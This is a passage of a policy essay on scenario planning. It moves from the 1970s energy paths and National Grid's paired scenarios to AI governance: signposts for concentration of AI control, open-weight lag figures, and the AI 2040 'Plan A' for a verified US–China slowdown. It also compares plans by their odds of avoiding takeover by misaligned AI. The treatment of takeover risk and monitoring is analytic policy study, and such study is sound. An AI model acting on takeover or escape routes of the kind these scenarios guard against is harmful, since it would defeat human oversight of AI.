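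His argument about investment also depended on the high energy demand in the hard path. If energy use had doubled, new power stations might well have crowded out everything else. It grew by only about a third, which left more room for both paths. So whether the paths excluded each other depended on how much energy people would use, and the paths also differed on that.

The critics were better than Lovins at judging supply. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien called his 35 quads of soft energy "highly improbable" and cited estimates that renewables would provide 4 to 6 per cent of energy in 2000. The actual share was 6 per cent. Lovins had also written that an industry making fuel from crops and waste could replace a third of the country's petrol if it were 10 to 14 times the size of American brewing and winemaking. The critics calculated that it would have to be about 150 times the size, because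 most of what breweries and wineries produce is not alcohol.

### Two British routes to the same target

In 2018 National Grid, which then ran Britain's electricity system, made decentralisation one of the two axes of its yearly scenarios. National Grid's *Future Energy Scenarios in five minutes* (2018) defines it as how close the production and management of energy are to the people who use it. The other axis was the speed of decarbonisation. Two of the four scenarios met the climate target of the time, an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050. Two Degrees did so in a more centralised way and Community Renewables in a more decentralised one. NESO's *2019 Future Energy Scenarios* (2019) kept the same framework. (NESO is the National Energy System Operator, which has since taken over the work.)

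This is a cleaner pair than Lovins's, because both scenarios reach the same goal and differ mainly in how they get there.

| Investment | Community Renewables | Two Degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 33 million by 2038 | 33 million by 2038 |
| Home insulation | Over 70% of homes reach a good standard by 2030 | The same |
| Electricity storage | 10 GW by 2030, 50 GW by 2050 | 10 GW by 2030, 35 GW by 2050 |
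| Cables to other countries | 17 GW by 2030 | 20 GW by 2030 |
| Main new power sources | Solar panels and onshore wind | Offshore wind, nuclear, and gas with carbon capture |
| Low-carbon heating | Mostly electric heat pumps | Hydrogen, with some district heating |
| Hydrogen produced in 2050 | 33 TWh | 265 TWh |

The first four rows are common to both scenarios until at least 2030, and the last three are not. (Capacity is in gigawatts, GW, and energy is in terawatt-hours, TWh.) In 2030 Community Renewables has 99 GW of low-carbon generating capacity and Two Degrees has 100 GW, compared with 47 GW in 2017, and their electricity demand differs by only 3 per cent. By 2050, however, Two Degrees uses more than twice as much gas and eight times as much hydrogen as Community Renewables. A planner in 2018 could therefore have backed electric cars, insulation and storage without knowing how decentralised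 the system would become, but would have had reason to hesitate before building a national hydrogen network.

The scenarios differ in where the generators would be. According to Current News' *Future Energy Scenarios 2018*, homes and businesses would have 23 GW of very small generators by 2050 in Community Renewables, compared with 7 GW in Two Degrees. A company that maintains local power lines needs to know which to expect, even if the national totals match. Two Degrees was only relatively centralised, since the share of local energy grew in all four scenarios.

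Some of the agreement came from the analysts' own inputs. NESO's *2020 Stakeholder Feedback Document* (2020) explains that analysts set each "driver", such as the growth of onshore wind, to high, medium or low before they run the detailed models. If they set electric cars to high in both scenarios, the match in the table just reflects that choice. They also made every scenario meet the official standards for reliable supply, as they had in earlier years. The pair therefore could not show whether decentralisation makes power cuts more or less likely, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

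### Why decentralisation lost its place

In June 2019, less than a year after the first set of scenarios appeared, the government replaced their shared target of an 80 per cent cut in emissions with net zero. The operator decided that its framework no longer fitted. Under the old target, gas without carbon capture could still heat some homes in 2050, but the new one left little room for it.

NESO's *Changes from FES 2019 to FES 2020* (2020) shows how the tougher target affected the list of investments. In 2019, only a side study of net zero had included generating energy from plants and waste while capturing the carbon, which removes carbon dioxide from the air overall. In 2020, every scenario included it. Comparing Two Degrees with Community Renewables could not have revealed the need for it, because both assumed the weaker target. Most of the shared investments remained, and the new scenarios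 had more electric cars and more renewable power than the old ones. Offshore wind, which had been a distinguishing feature of Two Degrees, now expanded in all four scenarios, as Archie Corliss explains in *FES 2020*.

The operator had also asked people in the industry and elsewhere which uncertainties mattered most. Thirty-four respondents rated nine possible axes. Decentralisation had the fourth-highest number of respondents calling it very important, but the second-highest number calling it unimportant. Workshop participants said the biggest uncertainty was how to heat buildings without emissions, with hydrogen and electricity as the main candidates. The operator considered electrification as the axis, decided it was too narrow, and chose "level of societal change", meaning how much disruption households and businesses would have to accept.

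A poll of 34 people, drawn largely from energy companies and networks, is weak evidence about which uncertainties matter. The argument about heat is stronger, because heat pumps and hydrogen boilers require very different building work in a home, whoever owns the power stations. The old pair of scenarios already contained this choice, since Community Renewables relied on heat pumps and Two Degrees on hydrogen, but the operator had presented it as a consequence of decentralisation. The operator says that these two scenarios most resemble Consumer Transformation and System Transformation in the 2020 set, so it kept much of the contrast under a more useful name.

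### A third kind of control

Both of these pairs treat centralisation as a single condition. The Transition Pathways project, a collaboration between British universities, separated corporate from state control in its three routes to low-carbon electricity by 2050. In Market Rules, large energy companies lead; in Central Co-ordination, the state directs investment; and in Thousand Flowers, local communities take the initiative. The first two routes could produce many of the same power stations, but if something went wrong, the public would have to restrain companies in one and the state in the other. The same difference separates private from nationalised AI.

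The project also tested its stories against engineering and economic models. Evelina Trutnevyte and colleagues compared Central Co-ordination with results from six models of the power system. They found that the story overestimated demand reduction and the contribution of wave and tidal power, and underestimated how much back-up capacity the system would need. Some of its targets were inconsistent, which had been hard to see because its account of who makes the decisions was convincing.

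### What the energy pairs achieved

Lovins's pair of scenarios was most useful for challenging official planners' belief that energy use and prosperity had to grow together. He described a richer country that used little more energy than before, and supported this with engineering evidence and comparisons with other countries. One study he cited found that Americans would use about a third less energy if they were as efficient as the Swedes. The contrast with the hard path exposed the planners' assumption, much as Shell's "three-miracles" scenario had exposed one about oil. But the contrast gave no reason to expect that efficiency and small renewable sources would arrive together.

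The British pair of scenarios was better for separating investments worth starting at once from those that depended on the route. That result held for only one climate target, and nobody can yet check the scenarios' figures for 2050.

Two cases are too few to show how often paired scenarios succeed. People also remember Lovins's article partly because its total for 2000 was so accurate, and they are less likely to write anniversary essays about pairs that got everything wrong.

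### Two reasons for caution about AI

Energy analysts had testable physical models. They knew how much heat a wall loses and how much fuel a power station wastes, so critics could calculate the quantities a scenario implied and check them. One of Simard's groups worked out that the soft path would require solar heating in virtually every home and commercial building by 2000, and alcohol made from plants to fuel 40 per cent of transport. Readers could then judge whether that was likely. AI policy has no comparable models for its main proposals.

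The physics was the reliable part of the energy scenarios. According to Lovins, the best economic forecasts of the time overestimated energy use in 2000 by some 60 to 70 per cent. His own worst errors came from expecting support that governments did not give. AI scenarios depend heavily on how governments, companies and criminals will behave, which is where the energy scenarios were weakest.

Energy equipment also changes slowly. Lovins thought that even a determined country would need 30 to 40 years to convert its towns to district heating, and a power station can run longer. This slow change is partly why the two British scenarios look so similar in 2030, and why planners could replace an axis after two years without wasting much. AI developers, by contrast, can release a more capable model within months, and anyone with suitable hardware can use a published model the same day. CFG's Plateau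 scenario, published in July 2025, was badly out of date by the end of 2026.

The buildings and power supplies behind AI change at a pace closer to that of energy systems. *The Road Not Yet Taken*, which RMI published for the fiftieth anniversary of Lovins's article, applies his contrast to data centres. It reports that forecasts of their electricity use are already reviving investment in gas-fired power stations and delaying the closure of coal plants, and argues that flexible computing and better use of existing grids could meet much of the need. RMI, which Lovins co-founded, has promoted the soft path for decades, so its optimism is unsurprising. But a power station built for a data centre could still be running long after the AI models it was meant to serve are obsolete, so the energy record is a much closer guide to decisions about such infrastructure than to decisions about the models.

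## Turning two scenarios into decisions that can be revised

A government that has tested its policies in both scenarios can adopt the robust ones at once. It should prepare the contingent ones without adopting them, and name in advance the signposts (observable facts) that would show which scenario the world is moving towards. If it has to act before the signposts are clear, it should prefer steps it can undo.

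For the three invented policies in the earlier scoring example, the result might look like this.

| Policy | What to do now | What would prompt a change |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and defences (robust) | Fund them and start | Auditors pass a model that then causes serious harm |
| Restrict release of weights (suits the decentralised world) | Draft an agreement and work out how countries would check it | Models that anyone can download come close to a dangerous capability |
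| Fund public computing and open models (suits the centralised world) | Choose sites, secure electricity and run a small pilot | Open-weight models fall a long way behind |

Preparation takes money and staff time, so a government can't prepare for everything. But a contingent policy that has only been described in a report will probably take effect too late.

### What makes a good signpost

A signpost should be observable, early, hard to game and linked to an action. Many plausible ones aren't observable. For example, the share of AI research that AI systems now do would be extremely informative, but the leading companies are best placed to measure it. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, notes that a company may hesitate to share such figures on its own.

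To be early enough, a signpost has to give more warning than the government needs:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a closed model turns out to be able to break into hospital networks, and open-weight models reach the same level six months later. Officials need one month to confirm the finding, three to agree on a response and twelve to strengthen the hospitals' defences. That makes 16 months, but they have only six, so they must do ten months of the work before the signpost appears.

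Companies also have a reason to influence any measure that could lead to regulation. RAND notes that the model Meta entered on a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. Measures can also stop working as AI improves, even if no one manipulates them. METR, a group that evaluates AI, tracked the length of the coding tasks that AI agents could complete alone. Daniel Kokotajlo says in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that METR has largely stopped publishing scores because AI has become too good for its test.

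RAND gives two examples of concrete triggers that should make planners revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios: AI completing software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Detecting the first depends on tests like METR's, which are now largely too easy for AI agents, and detecting the second depends on figures that companies may not disclose.

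The same report warns against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy dramatically. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. This warning partly conflicts with the advice to set explicit triggers, but a government can follow both by making the review automatic and leaving the response open. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a named minister could have 30 days to adopt the prepared policy or publish reasons for waiting.

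### Harder scenarios and opposite ones

RAND wants governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and RAND thinks they should treat early AGI the same way, concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, particularly those nobody is ready for. This is sensible because AGI has not happened yet, so forecasters have no track record of predicting it.

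RAND adds that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that are also useful in easier ones. This is mostly true when the scenarios differ in when AGI arrives. A government that trains evaluators in case AGI arrives in 2030 will still have them if it arrives in 2045. But RAND acknowledges exceptions even here, since regulating too early can hold back open-source developers and favour large companies that can afford to comply.

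The advice works only if the scenarios can be ranked by difficulty. Here, one scenario is harder than another if every policy that works in it also works in the other. The centralised and decentralised worlds can't be ranked this way. With a pass mark of 5 in the earlier table, restricting release passes only in the decentralised world and public computing passes only in the centralised one. A government that prepared for the decentralised world because it seemed harder might create licences and powers to stop releases. If the world turned out to be centralised, two dominant companies or an ambitious president could use those against everyone else.

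There may also be little time to watch and adjust. RAND suggests that security policy should respond to what AI has shown it can do, while labour policy can respond to observed effects on jobs. The labour advice assumes that disruption takes years. If AI quickly automated a wide range of office work, retraining might not help, and a government can't build a new system of unemployment insurance in a few weeks. When the report appeared, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. If they are right, annual reviews will certainly be too slow, and much of what the report recommends will come too late.

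RAND's two triggers measure how fast AI is advancing. AI could automate half of all AI research whether there are three developers or three hundred, so a government that cares about centralisation also needs other signposts.

### Four signposts for who controls AI

The thresholds in the last column are suggestions, to show what a usable rule might look like.

| Signpost | Latest reading | What should prompt a review |
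|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open-weight model behind closed ones | 93 days (3 December 2026) | More than 12 months, or less than one |
| Developers close to the lead | At least three within six months (3 December 2026) | Fewer than three |
| Shares of computing power | United States 80%, China 8%, others 12% (a scenario's assumption) | One company holds more than half |
| State control over release | Voluntary American review, with no power to block (2026) | A government gains or uses a power to block |

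For the first signpost, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In GO-Science's most centralised scenario, open models are about 18 months behind, so this signpost currently points away from that scenario.

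The measured lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. If open developers released a model with a 64-day lag every 120 days, the lag would range between 64 and 184 days and average 124. That is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI, a research institute, found for the early months of 2026.

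The lag between open-weight and frontier models also depends on the subject. In cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a lag of about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. A government worried about crime should watch the cyber figure.

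A more serious weakness is that the lag is measured only against closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the leading company stopped releasing its best systems, open models would appear to catch up while control was becoming more concentrated.

Raschka's figures also put at least three developers within six months of the lead: Anthropic (Claude), Moonshot (Kimi) and Amazon. Other companies with closed models, such as OpenAI and Google, would probably add to the count. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a ranking from 1 September in which the top four models were closed and the next four open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the ranking comes from an independent tester. However, the ranking lists models rather than developers,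 and one company can have several.

The figures for computing power are much weaker. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, they are assumptions in *AI 2040*, a scenario discussed below, about the split before its international deal. National shares also don't show who owns the machines. A government would need to know the largest company's share to judge the risk of a monopoly or a coup.

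The US government's control over the release of AI models is growing, mostly by informal means. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the June order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported a plan to leave these models out of the vetting. The White House finalised its testing framework that month but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that most open-source developers had no preview of it.

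Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that later in September the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers saw them. Yet Mozilla says Washington also debated a ban, presumably on open models, and decided against it. Since a government can exert control by asking, a good signpost would count the releases that companies delay or withhold at its request, as well as any new legal powers.

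### Forecasts as signposts

A forecast can give earlier warning than an observed event because it can change before the event happens. Foresight Institute's questions on Metaculus cover key milestones in its Tool AI and d/acc scenarios. The launch announcement gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which pathway forecasters thought more likely. Anyone who uses the questions as signposts will need the current forecasts from Metaculus. The $5,000 prize Foresight offered was shared among the eight people who contributed the best comments, so it rewarded good arguments rather than accurate forecasts.

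A milestone is also useful only if it is much more likely in one scenario than in the other. Suppose cheap home batteries have a 60 per cent chance of arriving in the d/acc world and a 50 per cent chance in the Tool AI world. If the batteries arrive, someone who began with even odds should raise their probability of d/acc only to 55 per cent. If the chance in the Tool AI world were 10 per cent, they should raise it to 86 per cent.

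### A future that mixes both ends

The four signposts don't all point to the same scenario. Access to models is fairly decentralised, while computing power probably isn't. Some mixtures may even be desirable, as Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Its recommended course, Plan A, begins in 2029, when the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* both recommends the deal and predicts what would follow from it.

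| Feature | In Plan A | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Dozens of companies in several countries | Decentralised |
| Access to models | Research is public and anyone can use the models, which run in monitored data centres | Mixed |
| Ownership | Companies keep their models | Decentralised |
| Computing power in 2040 | United States 35%, China 20%, others 45% | Decentralised |
| Rules | An international deal limits the pace, and each country regulates its own companies | Centralised |

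The common rules make the wide spread of developers possible. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if nobody may race ahead and all research is public, other companies and countries will naturally catch up. The option of strict rules with many developers is missing from a pair of scenarios in which one world has strict rules and few developers and the other has weak rules and many developers.

The United States and China would each send auditors to the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Each would build its new data centres within easy reach of the other, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that if one broke the deal, the other could destroy them.

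### How the plans compare

*AI 2040* calls its method "scenario scrutiny". It starts with a policy and tests whether anyone can write a detailed, plausible story in which that policy succeeds. In the paper's view, most AI policy proposals would fail this test. GO-Science's workshops instead start with a given world and examine how a policy would do in it.

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other American responses. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces Eli Lifland's estimates of the results and the range of odds that five *AI 2040* authors gave for each plan happening.

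| Plan | Avoids takeover by misaligned AI | Great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

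Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development, has no estimates. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. 80,000 Hours gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. It also reports that Kokotajlo, from the same team as Lifland, puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, whereas Lifland's table implies a 28 per cent chance of an AI takeover alone.

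In the short stories about Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance. The comparison is stronger because it depends largely on this one identifiable choice. However, Astral Codex Ten explains that America also makes only good decisions in the main story. Lifland's estimates partly correct for this by covering better and worse ways of carrying out each plan.

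A reader of *AI 2040*, the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), objected that no plan has the government simply take over the AI companies. Plan B comes close, because it merges the main American laboratories into a project under the president, but it also includes sabotage of China. A plan for nationalisation without sabotage would be useful for comparing private with state control.

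### The main criticisms

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, includes many objections to the plan. Some critics say that America or China would never agree to the deal, and others say that it is too fast or too slow. Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise that superintelligence would be close to omnipotent. If he is right, the plan requires large sacrifices to avoid a danger that doesn't exist. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers, and prefers a shutdown.

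The reply to Soares is that a long halt would be unstable. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5 per cent of chips might also build a dangerous AI after a decade or more, and cheaper technology would eventually make cheating easy.

Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complains that readers struggle to tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. Thezvi replies that a story must follow one path and that every real future contains unlikely events. Both points are true, but a government still needs to know which unlikely events the plan depends on.

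Forethought's more specific objection is that if Plan A collapsed, AI could then improve itself much faster than if nobody had signed the deal. The plan pauses progress in software but lets computing power grow, roughly 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would be 25 (5²) times faster in 2033, taking about two weeks, and 625 (5⁴) times faster in 2040, taking less than a day.

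Forethought also doubts that the threat to destroy data centres is credible. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have to give up its own data centres to punish it. Before the attack, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. Afterwards, both would rely on machines in protected storage, where the American advantage is ten to one, so China would have good reason not to carry out its threat.

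### Keeping options open

Forethought would start the other way round, by halting hardware growth and letting software advance slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add computing power later. If they built the data centres first and then changed their minds, they would have to destroy very valuable property. But *AI 2040* also appeals to reversibility. Hamamoto explains that a data centre can be switched off, whereas nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. Both arguments are reasonable, and they differ over which mistake would be harder to correct.

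Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. Publishing a model's weights is permanent. A government can repeal a restriction on publishing them, but the companies that might have competed may have closed by then. A restriction that expires after two years unless parliament renews it would limit but not remove that damage.

In the scoring example, the point at which a government should change policy depends on how many points it loses by switching. Let *p* be the chance of the centralised world. Restricting release was worth 9 − 7*p* and public computing 4 + 5*p*, so if switching loses nothing, a government should change policy when *p* crosses 42 per cent. If switching loses 1 point in either direction, it should move from public computing to restriction only when *p* falls below a third, and back again only when *p* rises above a half. In between, it should keep whichever policy it has.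 If moving from openness to restriction loses 3 points, because copies of the models remain in circulation, *p* has to fall below a sixth. A government should therefore want more evidence before adopting a policy that is harder to undo.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Those rules need a probability, even a rough one, and so does any trigger. An official who decides to act when the open-weight lag passes 12 months has judged that the centralised world is likely enough at that point to justify acting.

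Probabilities also help in deciding where to put effort, which the stories alone cannot do. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 0.47 points, while moving it to Plan C+, domestic regulation, raises it by 0.20. Campaigning for domestic regulation is therefore the better use of effort if it is at least 2.4 times as easy to bring about as Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

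The first objection is that the numbers may be unreliable. If the 45 per cent for Plan C+ were really 55, the 2.4 would fall to 1.6. RAND rates specific predictions about AGI as unreliable signals, and points out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance does little to show whether a given policy would change it. Forecasts can also alter what they predict, for example by attracting investment. CFG also worries that, in practice, policymakers would argue about the odds.

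These objections are strongest against assigning a probability to a whole story, which almost certainly won't happen exactly as written. People can assign a probability to a broader statement, such as "open-weight models will stay within six months of the lead until the end of 2028", and check it later.

Officials don't need to agree on the exact chance of a centralised world. If one puts it at 55 per cent and another at 80, they can still agree on a policy that would change only if the chance were below a third. When their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, they should look for further evidence or choose a step they can reverse. If they record and date their estimates, they can later find out whose judgement was better.
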